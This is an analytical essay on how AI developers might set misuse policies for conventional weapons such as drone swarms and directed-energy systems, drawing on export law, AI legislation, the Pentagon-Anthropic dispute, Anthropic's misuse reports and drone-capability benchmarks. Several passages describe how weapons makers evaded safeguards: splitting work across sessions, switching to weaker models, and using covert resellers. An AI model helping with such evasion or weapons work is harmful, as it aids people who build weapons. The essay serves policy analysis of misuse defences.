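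The directed-energy entry is the best written of the three for a developer's purposes. It describes what a weapon does to its target, and it excludes effects that are "incidental, accidental, or collateral", so an industrial laser isn't a weapon merely because it could injure someone. It also covers microwave weapons and lasers that dazzle people temporarily, both of which the treaty on blinding lasers leaves out.

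A separate clause covers directed-energy weapons still in development if the Defense Department is funding them, unless the contract identifies civilian uses too. This brings new designs under control before anyone has described them in detail. AI developers rarely know who is funding a customer's project, but they could ask the customer.

### Why a developer can't just copy the lists

Export rules govern transfers, usually to foreigners, so a licence officer wants to know what is leaving the country and who will receive it. If an American in Ohio asked a model for help building an armed drone to use against a neighbour, no export would take place. The police would care a great deal, but the Munitions List would be of little use to them. The government may also license the sale of a missile to an ally, while an AI company may not want its public chatbot to help anyone design one.

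The rules also exempt published information. ITAR excludes material in the public domain and general scientific principles that schools and universities teach, and the Commerce Department's regulations have similar exclusions. These exemptions make sense for export officials, who can't recall a textbook already in foreign libraries, but much less sense for a language model. One of the main worries about AI is that it could collect scattered public facts, correct the mistakes in them and guide an amateur through the work, and every fact in such an answer might be exempt.

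Export law may still cover some of what a model does. The Munitions List covers "defense services", which include helping foreigners with certain military work, and developers need lawyers to tell them when a model's answer might count as one. But developers must comply with export law whatever their usage policies say, and it doesn't determine which technologies need their own tests and classifiers.

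Several of the controls under section 1758 also protect an American lead in chipmaking, such as those on software for designing advanced transistors and a method of polishing silicon wafers. These technologies might eventually benefit a rival's army, but nobody expects a customer to use them to hurt people. A developer that built a classifier for every controlled item would spend much of its money on dangers that have little to do with misuse.

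The lists are still useful. Engineers and lawyers have argued over the wording for years, and a developer writing a policy on laser weapons should read Category XVIII first. It could also review its own categories whenever a new entry is added to the lists.

### The risks named in AI law

Laws written for AI developers avoid some of these problems because they deal with what a model might enable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

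OpenAI's governance framework has the same four categories, which is probably why it includes persuasion, a category OpenAI had earlier dropped from its Preparedness Framework. If so, OpenAI reinstated persuasion because it was on a government-backed list, even though it did not meet the company's own criteria.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same figures. Under the law, the incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

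- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This produces an odd result for drone swarms. If a model flew armed drones into a crowd with nobody supervising it, the attack could count. If a model instead taught a terrorist to build the same swarm and the terrorist directed the attack, it would not count, even if just as many people died, because the law counts that kind of help only for CBRN weapons.

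New York's RAISE Act began with a similar design. The version that legislators passed in 2025 set a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a CBRN weapon or by criminal conduct from a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law.

None of these texts names a conventional weapon, although a company searching for other risks under the EU code could identify one. Export law lists drone swarms as military technology, while AI law mostly leaves them to the company's judgement. Anyone who wants governments to set the categories has to say which kind of law should prevail, and neither was written to decide which technologies deserve their own misuse policy.

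### The dispute over "all lawful use"

In 2026, the US government went much further, arguing that when the military is the customer, the law should be the only limit on how it uses a model.

The dispute began with contracts the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

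President Trump announced on 27 February that the government would cancel its contract with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, an under secretary said the concern was that someone could subvert the models and sabotage an operation. The newsletter also notes that no other AI company, even in China, had faced an equivalent sanction.

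Hegseth used two different laws, as Anthropic explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. They have disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation in March. The post *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes Lin's finding that punishing Anthropic for its public criticism was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August, Lin struck down that designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

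A federal appeals court in Washington considered the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. In April the court declined to suspend it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

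On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those contractors run for it, but Lin's ruling prevents it from cutting Anthropic off from military contractors altogether.

### Whether a company may be stricter than the law

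Nobody in this dispute denies that a company can set strict rules for the public. Much of what usage policies prohibit is legal, and Anthropic doesn't need a statute to refuse to help a customer arm a drone. Even *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier that becomes essential to the armed forces and then keeps control over lawful military uses.

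This objection is serious because commanders can't plan around a tool that may refuse an order, and they can't renegotiate a contract in the middle of a battle. There is also a democratic argument, since Americans elect the president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made this argument in April. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

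The argument would be stronger if the law set clear limits for a company to defer to. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, found no act of Congress that specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. A company that agrees to allow all lawful uses in this field therefore comes close to allowing whatever the Pentagon, its customer, currently permits.

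Anthropic also had a technical reason for its limit on weapons, which was that AI isn't yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous ones. A manufacturer is well placed to judge this. At a hearing in May, two of the appeal judges made a similar point in the government's favor. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model is "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If they are right, that is a reason for the Pentagon to be wary of depending on Claude, but it is at least as good a reason to keep Claude out of weapons that fire without human approval.

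It seems better to treat the law as a minimum. A company may offer its product with tighter restrictions, and a government that dislikes them may buy from someone else. As the legal blog Notice & Comment observes, the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, but it invoked a rarely used security law. The Pentagon's worry about reliability could justify ending a contract, but it is a much weaker reason for pressing other companies to drop Anthropic too.

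### When the government is the customer

A government that buys AI for its armed forces also has an interest in what counts as misuse. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Four AI companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", with uses from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for two-way information sharing. Officials who are paying for such tools are unlikely to list them as dangerous.

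AI laws mostly leave out this kind of customer. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. There are good reasons for this, since California can't regulate the US Army and EU members keep control of their own defence. But a developer following these laws would get the least guidance about the customers most likely to build advanced weapons.

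That leaves the contract, which can be hard to rely on. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, and *All Lawful Use* disputes the company's claim that the terms rule out autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that its models would run only in the cloud and not on the weapons, but software in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do. The company also said that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, but one clause permits "all lawful purposes" without fixing a date. OpenAI later amended the agreement to address surveillance, but sceptics still found the wording vague.

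The post concedes that OpenAI's limits might hold if the company has the right to program its models to refuse some lawful requests. OpenAI had not shown the part of the contract that would give it this right.

A developer can reasonably give governments different terms from the public, since armies can lawfully do things that private citizens cannot. It could still publish which hazard categories it relaxes for government customers and which it relaxes for no one. Without such a list, a ban on helping with drone swarms might apply to a student but not to an air force, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

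## What harm gets through while no category exists

The case for giving a technology its own misuse policy early depends on how much harm occurs while the developer waits. If a general ban on weapons already stops most of the harm, the developer can wait for signs of a potential catastrophe, or follow a government list that arrives years late, and little extra harm will result. The delay is much harder to defend if customers are building missiles in the meantime.

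The most detailed public evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It covers operations that Anthropic's investigators broke up between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from fake dating apps to biological research. Anthropic first identified weapons software as a kind of misuse after its previous threat report, published in November 2025.

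The investigators picked the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. They found most of the weapons cases during internal inquiries into suspected weapons development, but Anthropic doesn't explain what raised the suspicion. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to reconstruct this kind of work from recovered hardware and public records, so even a hand-picked sample of what weapons makers typed is a new kind of evidence.

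### Six weapons cases

| User | What they used Claude for | How far the work got | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software, as part of one rocket programme and two missile programmes | A test launch of a rocket, which apparently failed | Blocked many requests, then banned the accounts |
| Someone in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A specification, a proposal and some software for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages, after many drafts | Banned the account |
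| A small team in Russia, probably freelancers | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards | Banned the accounts |
| A military researcher in China | Software for planning how to jam and suppress air defences | Twelve versions of a suite with about 16 modules | Banned the accounts |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Finding suppliers and drafting tenders, probably for government and defence customers | Several purchases under way, including an order described as already shipped | Banned the account and watched for new ones |
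| A defence intelligence writer in China | Collecting public information on directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Briefings meant for senior officials | Banned the account and watched for related ones |

The Yemeni cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. The cell ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Within hours of the rocket test, the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

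The user with the anti-torpedo project claimed to represent a manufacturer in the American defence sector. After each draft of the proposal, they had Claude critique it as a hostile expert and used the criticism to improve the next draft. The specification was supposed to win a manufacturer's approval, which the system needed before it could move on to certification and testing.

The Russian team designed its drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The team started work in mid-May 2026, at most three and a half months before the end of the period Anthropic's investigation covered. The Chinese air-defence software could rank an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability. Partway through the project, its author changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

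Anthropic doesn't report that any of these projects hurt anyone. The general ban and a team of investigators ended six projects before they caused any known injury, and none came close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. This is a fair argument for reserving hazard categories for potential catastrophes.

But the users kept whatever Claude had already written for them. The cell in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline, so Anthropic's claim that banning every account it could link to a weapons developer "shut down the whole operation" is too strong, at least in that case. In one of the surveillance cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, and the system kept running after the ban because it used local models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.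 If the rocket software or the drone software ever works, the damage will come long after the accounts have closed, and Anthropic may never learn of it.

### The ban was already in force

Anthropic's usage policy prohibited weapons design and development throughout this period, so the company could close these accounts without amending it. At least three of the six groups were also breaking another rule, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude where they live. A new clause is unlikely to deter people who have already disguised their location to get an account.

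Detection came late, because Anthropic built its dedicated weapons classifiers only after finding misuse of this kind. Its older safeguards still blocked many of the Yemeni requests and flagged material that helped investigators link the air-defence software to Chinese military research institutes. Anthropic hasn't published the share of requests those safeguards stopped, so "many" could mean nine in ten or fewer than half.

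These cases partly support the people who want to ban harmful purposes. Their rule covered every weapon involved, including some that no drafter would have thought to list, but it had no effect until someone looked for violations. For those who want to name technologies early, the cases support adding the expensive parts of a hazard category, such as classifiers and specialist reviewers, but give little reason to add wording to the usage policy.

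How much those layers would have helped depends on why the safeguards missed the work, and the reasons vary widely.

### Engineering that looks ordinary, and engineering that doesn't

Much of the software that steers a rocket would be ordinary in a delivery drone or a university club's rocket. The Yemeni cell hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single conversation revealed the purpose. Someone has to examine the sessions together to detect this, because a classifier that reads one conversation at a time has little evidence to use, even if its designers thought carefully about missiles.

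Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Most of what the team did with Claude may well have been harmless, and a company that reviewed a random sample of its requests would probably have taken no action.

Other parts of these projects were much more obviously military. The drone team trained its targeting system on Ukrainian combat footage, sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and repeatedly used a location in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target. The air-defence planner listed a command bunker and major air bases in Taiwan. A specification for aiming weapons at torpedoes has no obvious civilian equivalent. Anthropic says the users in all four development cases divided up their work to conceal its full nature, but these details reveal its military purpose even in isolation.

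A classifier trained on weapons examples should have caught some of the undisguised engineering while inconveniencing few legitimate customers. The lack of a category seems to have done the most harm here, because catching this work mainly required someone at the company to be responsible for looking for it. The disguised engineering would have been hard to catch under any policy.

### Shopping lists

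The Moscow procurement manager wanted German magnetic sensors, several thousand wafers for spacecraft solar cells, and oxygen equipment for aircrew. The manager also won a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, wrote emails asking for quotes, and helped work out the cost of routing goods through other countries. The manager said some of the customers were government bodies or defence companies. Anthropic couldn't confirm who the others were.

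A hazard category for drone swarms, satellites or lasers would not have covered any of this. Dual-use parts can go into many different weapons or into none, and an AI developer can't tell which from a request for a price quote. Anthropic says such work is particularly hard to identify because the requests "seem individually mundane".

The only things in the account that weren't mundane were briefings the manager had Claude write to a director, which described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. A detector for sanctions evasion might have found those briefings, and one of them would have been enough to justify reading the rest of the account. But sanctions evasion is a kind of conduct, so a developer would never create a category for it by adding one technology after another. Banks have long had to look for this sort of pattern by checking who their customers are and where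 the money goes, which a model's developer is poorly placed to see.

### Reading about weapons

Across dozens of sessions, the intelligence writer in China asked Claude about directed-energy weapons, especially a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for use against drone swarms that had become public only days before. The writer never tried to build anything, but wanted to work out which device powered the weapon, who supplied the parts, and how China might copy or counter it. Claude also helped compile a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave programmes and trace the published ownership of suppliers.

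All the sources Anthropic describes were open or commercial. A defence journalist or a graduate student might ask many of the same questions, and an analyst in Washington certainly would. Anthropic doesn't say which of its rules this person broke, but it seems to object more to who the person was than to the research itself.

A named category for directed-energy weapons might have exposed the account sooner, because requests about microwave weapons are rare enough for a person to review. Blocking these requests would be a mistake, because it would mostly keep the public from learning about weapons that governments have chosen to reveal. A government list wouldn't settle the matter either, because US export rules exempt published information. Nobody in these six cases was using Claude to build a laser or microwave weapon, so Anthropic's findings offer only limited support for creating a category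 for either.

### Toxins that the biology classifier let through

Anthropic has had a full hazard category for biological weapons since well before September 2026. It published five biology cases alongside the weapons cases, and they give some idea of what a category can do.

In one case, a researcher spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments with bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its better models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and far less than a stronger model would have given. If classifiers had also blocked the weapons developers' work on the better models, Claude might have been a much poorer substitute for a software engineer.

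A classifier can also give investigators a lead. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Staff investigated the request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web.

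In one of the two toxin cases, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to catalogue venom components and design new molecules from them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the collection also included starting points for substances that paralyse. In the other case, a researcher on a national programme used Claude to redesign a range of toxins and told it to keep the descriptions in quarterly progress reports vague.

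The biology classifier let nearly all of this through, and Anthropic says this was "by design". The company had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were professional scientists and the molecules were new. Anthropic eventually banned them because they were in unsupported regions, not for any reason related to toxins.

A catastrophe test can leave gaps within a category as well as between categories. Anthropic used one to decide which biology content its classifier should block, so the classifier didn't cover anything less than a known mass-casualty weapon. The chemical weapons treaty's schedules had a similar gap, because they didn't list the agent used to poison Navalny. The treaty still applied because it also defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. A classifier can't rely on purpose like this, because an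 expert's technical question about a toxin often contains no evidence of intent.

Widening the classifier would also harm legitimate users. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, for example, but doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines and muscle spasms. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. That may be right, but Anthropic already runs such a programme and so has an interest in this conclusion.

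The fifth case raises a doubt about sending people to weaker models, because a fallback model can still be very capable. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the research focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Opus 5 is also the model Anthropic uses when it won't let Fable 5 answer a biology question.

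### What other developers have found

Google reported something similar to the directed-energy case much earlier. Its *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes how government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries used the Gemini assistant. One Iranian group researched how to jam satellite signals and stop drones. Others asked about particular drone models, Israel's missile defences and the jamming of F-35 fighters. A group called APT42 used Gemini to translate and explain public information about defence systems.

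Google therefore had evidence of state-backed interest in a counter-satellite technique about twenty months before Anthropic published its weapons cases. It was weak evidence of misuse, because Google describes this group's interest as an effort to understand defences in warfare. A country that fears jamming also has good reason to read about it. A strict advocate of early naming might still have put counter-satellite weapons on a watch list that January.

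Google concluded that the groups had become more productive but had not developed new capabilities. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* notes that this matched what Microsoft and OpenAI had found the year before. These conclusions are now old, and by November 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had moved from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents, which is closer to how the Yemeni cell worked.

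The two companies also searched differently. Google started with known hacking groups and read their requests, so it would probably have missed a missile engineer with no history of hacking. Anthropic's investigators were looking for weapons development. Some of the difference between their findings must come from how they searched, and some from the twenty months of progress in between.

OpenAI's recent publications don't fill the gap. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) concerns a fake expert community, and OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, concerns invented journalists and a think tank. OpenAI has published on influence operations for years and may look harder for them than for weapons work, so the lack of weapons cases in these reports is weak evidence that nobody builds weapons with ChatGPT.

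Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude throughout, stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. Microsoft had described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware in July 2026, which provides a useful check on Anthropic's account. Anthropic treats the case as a cyber operation, so the people who handle cyberattacks are already responsible for some of the harm that a drone category would address.

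Independent investigators have mostly studied finished weapons and the governments behind them. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, examined Iran's use of AI and suggested that Russia might share the technology and tactics of its AI-equipped drones with Iran. If AI reaches Iranian drones mainly this way, no developer's misuse policy will have much effect on it.

### How far to trust the cases

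Outsiders have to take most of Anthropic's account on trust. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a complaint on X that the company keeps making unverifiable claims that journalists repeat uncritically. Critics also accuse AI companies of spreading panic to show how powerful their models are. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI two days after the publication, so alarming examples were useful to the company.

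Anthropic had met the same criticism in November 2025, when it announced that Chinese hackers had used Claude to automate most of an attack. One critic in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the company had left out the technical traces that security reports normally include, such as the tools and internet addresses the attackers used. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that experts thought the company had played down the human role. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quoted the researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

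Anthropic has since partly addressed this by listing technical traces that other defenders can look for in several of the 2026 hacking and fraud cases. It gives no such list for the weapons cases. That may be unavoidable, since a rocket programme doesn't leave traces on a victim's network, but it means readers can't check these cases the way they can check a hacking report.

Anthropic also disclosed a lot that reflects badly on it. Its safeguards let through part of a missile programme's work. The platform behind the chikungunya request returned within days of being banned, and Claude then wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology questions to a rival's more permissive model. A cynic could reply that disclosing even these failures promotes Claude by showing how useful it is. The conversations probably took place roughly as Anthropic describes them, but its judgements about who the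 users were deserve more caution.

News coverage sometimes dropped that caution. The headline of Shalev (2026), *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, names the Houthis as the builders, although the article points out that Anthropic never uses the word "Houthi" and that the Associated Press wrote of users in "Houthi-held Yemen".

A more substantial objection is that Claude may have made little difference. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, Schneier (2026) expects many more such cases because AI spreads expertise. But Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, replied that guiding a rocket with a mobile phone is a group project for second-year undergraduates, and that open-source code for it is easy to find.

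Robinson is probably right that the knowledge was available, and Anthropic concedes that these users already had expertise and access to the hardware. But the Yemeni cell seems to have been short of programmers, and Claude did the work of several at very little cost. A developer that mainly asks whether a novice could now make a weapon can easily overlook this kind of uplift, which saves skilled people time. Anthropic's lower threshold for CBRN weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and nobody in the six weapons cases fits that description.

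How much time Claude saved is unknown. For its hacking cases, Anthropic tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth. For the weapons cases, it mostly charts where in the development process people used Claude and, for the drone swarm, how mature the resulting systems were. The charts don't include an estimate of what each team would have achieved without Claude, which OpenAI's "net new" criterion would require.

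Anthropic also did not publish a rate, so the six cases in nine months could be nearly all the serious weapons work on Claude or a small fraction of it. The company came closer to a count for biology, where it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Outsiders would learn far more about the harm that waiting allows from a similar search for weapons engineering, published with the number of accounts examined, than from another set of striking examples.

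Some misuse is invisible to the company. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Google suspected this when it saw Russian hackers making little use of Gemini. The person who wrote the air-defence software had a privately hosted model connected to the project while also using Claude.

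Because people can also use other models, Anthropic's cases probably understate how much weapons work people do with AI. For the same reason, an earlier weapons category might only have moved some of that work to models without safeguards. If everyone could switch without any disadvantage, a category would achieve almost nothing.

The biology cases suggest that switching models has drawbacks for misusers. The bird flu researcher could have turned to an open-weight model but continued for weeks with two of Anthropic's weakest. The reseller's customers went to considerable trouble to keep using American models, and the reseller's developer returned within days of losing access. While the best closed models are better at this work than the alternatives, blocking access to them hinders a weapons maker. That advantage lasts only until open models catch up, so an AI developer that waits for more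 cases loses time in which its safeguards can make the most difference.

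## Whether a category can be defined, tested and enforced

Blocking weapons work on the best closed models hinders a weapons maker only if the developer can recognise that work and the models are much better at it than free alternatives. A general ban helps with neither problem. A hazard category helps only if somebody can define weapons work, measure how well models do it, and detect it. Developers have made a promising start on this for nuclear weapons. For drones, they have detailed tests, but the line between weapons work and other work is blurred, and there is almost no published evidence about detection.

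### Testing models on drone software

Anthropic's September 2026 military tests compared five models on software for small simulated drones. Four were Claude models (Opus 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5), and the fifth was Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model.

In the strike test, a model must write software that steers a drone, without GPS, into a vehicle on a road. The drone starts in the air a few hundred metres away. The model gets twelve launches, and after each one it receives feedback on what went wrong and can edit its code. Anthropic ran five such trials in each of nine settings, or 540 launches per model. It scored the share of launches that hit, so a model that took eleven launches to find a working solution did badly.

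In the payload test, the model writes software to drop weights on a target, and a flight succeeds if the median miss is five metres or less.

| Model | Strike: parked, visible vehicle | Strike: vehicle at road speed | Strike: all nine settings | Payload: stationary target | Payload: slowly moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | Nearly all | 76% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 92% | 77% |
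| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | Nearly all | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 83% | 53% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 92% | Missed most |

Some of these differences are tiny. Each strike setting had 60 launches, so the two Mythos models' scores against a vehicle at road speed are only two hits apart. Scores varied much more with the difficulty of the setting. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches, and no model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys.

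A third test required the drone to fly a route in wind while its GPS might be missing or false. With accurate GPS, every model except Sonnet 5 completed the route. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 finished within five metres of the destination on about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 typically ended up more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded in the hardest setting.

For a misuse policy, the gaps between models' scores matter more than the scores themselves. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so a classifier on Claude can only withhold the capability Claude offers beyond Kimi K3's. That difference is small for dropping a weight on a stationary target and very large for hitting a vehicle. A developer with few reviewers would do better to concentrate them on guidance software than to spread them evenly across everything related to armed drones.

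The results also suggest that one of Anthropic's usual remedies would not work for drones. Anthropic reroutes flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, but Opus 5 was the strongest model overall on drone software. Anthropic would have to refuse flagged drone requests or send them to a much weaker model.

Anthropic found smaller gaps between models when it tested them on finding people. Given a week of posts from each of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users, Mythos Preview guessed where they lived with a median error of 20 kilometres, compared with 26 for Kimi K3 and 31 for Sonnet 5. At least one of the six models placed 8% of the users within a kilometre, though Anthropic thinks some of those were lucky guesses. In a separate test on invented social media accounts, Mythos Preview needed about 11 minutes to assess material that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. The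 skill is worrying, but Anthropic concludes that it is now common across models, so a classifier on any one of them would protect few people.

### Following a person around an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested a more ambiguous ability in Project Pilot. The task in the resulting benchmark, Drone-Bench, is to fly a small drone through an office, find a particular person from a photograph, and follow them. Both rescuers and stalkers could use this ability.

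Andon Labs divided the task into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone, flying between rooms, recognising the person, and following them. It simulated each part so that it could test models many times. To pass, a model had to match the performance of software that Andon's staff had written with the help of coding agents. The company tested 15 models from three developers, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models generally got further.

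Fable 5 did best, passing every part except mapping, where the best score was about 47% of the pass mark. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's software did, but it couldn't get from room to room by itself, and in one flight it mistook a wall for a doorway.

The news coverage was more dramatic. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a cheap drone following its target through doorways. A drone did complete the whole task, but it used software that Andon's staff and the coding agents had developed together. This may be the more important result for misuse. The staff were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, and a weapons maker has no reason to leave all the work to the model, as the cell in Yemen did not.

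Anthropic and Andon Labs acknowledge that the drones flew slowly, in one office, with few people around. Nobody tested them outdoors or in a crowd.

### What a score can decide

Drone-Bench has three useful properties for a test that might one day delay a release. It is a simulation, which is good for comparing models and spotting trends. It scores the parts of the task separately, so a developer can see that mapping is the only obstacle left and won't be surprised when a model suddenly does the whole task. Andon Labs has also kept the benchmark from Anthropic, so Anthropic can't train a model on it, even by accident.

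Choosing a threshold score is much harder. If a model hits a simulated truck on half its launches, nobody knows how many more people would die as a result. Anthropic's graphics are far simpler than a real road, which makes the task easier in some ways, but camouflage works better in the simulation than it would outdoors, which makes it harder. The models also had no internet access, no existing software to adapt, and no human partner. Anthropic therefore calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling", so a model that scores below the threshold might still be dangerous in practice.

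A developer also has to decide whether to base a threshold on a model's best result or its average. Fable 5 passed four of the five parts of Drone-Bench in at least one of ten runs, but only three on average. Models' average results lag about six months behind their best ones. If a model is flying the drone, the average matters, since a failure may destroy the aircraft. But someone who uses a model to write software can run it ten times, test the results and keep the best. The best run is the better guide to that kind of misuse, so the threshold should apply about six months earlier.

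These two kinds of use may need separate tests, because a model could be bad at flying a drone but good at programming, or the reverse. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* tested models by having them control a drone directly, and found that small open models navigated well but were bad at following the required protocol and at stopping.

None of these tests measures uplift. To measure it, a developer would need to give two groups of similar engineers the same harmless task, such as making a drone follow a moving buoy, and let only one group use the model. This would cost more than a simulation but far less than a laboratory study in biology, and no developer appears to have published such a study. Without one, the drone tests don't track severe harm closely enough to meet OpenAI's "measurable" criterion. They are good enough to justify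 building a classifier, but they are weaker grounds for holding back a model.

### Drawing a boundary around drones

A company has to define weapons work before it can detect it. Anthropic acknowledges in its advertisement for a conventional weapons specialist that a "crisp boundary" is difficult to define because civilian engineers use the same components.

*Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes a research project in which an AI model wrote all the code for a drone's command and control station, including live mapping and autonomous missions, and the researchers used it to fly a real drone. A classifier that looked for phrases like "command and control" and "autonomous mission" would have flagged almost every session, even though the researchers weren't building a weapon.

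Anthropic's usage policy partly avoids this by naming functions. The weapons clause covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and most civilian drones need none of these. Software that follows a person is a less clear case. It could be part of a weapon, but the policy's surveillance section also bans tracking people without their consent. The same software could film a cyclist who wants a video of the ride or track a stalker's victim, so a reviewer can't tell from the code whether the person being followed has consented.

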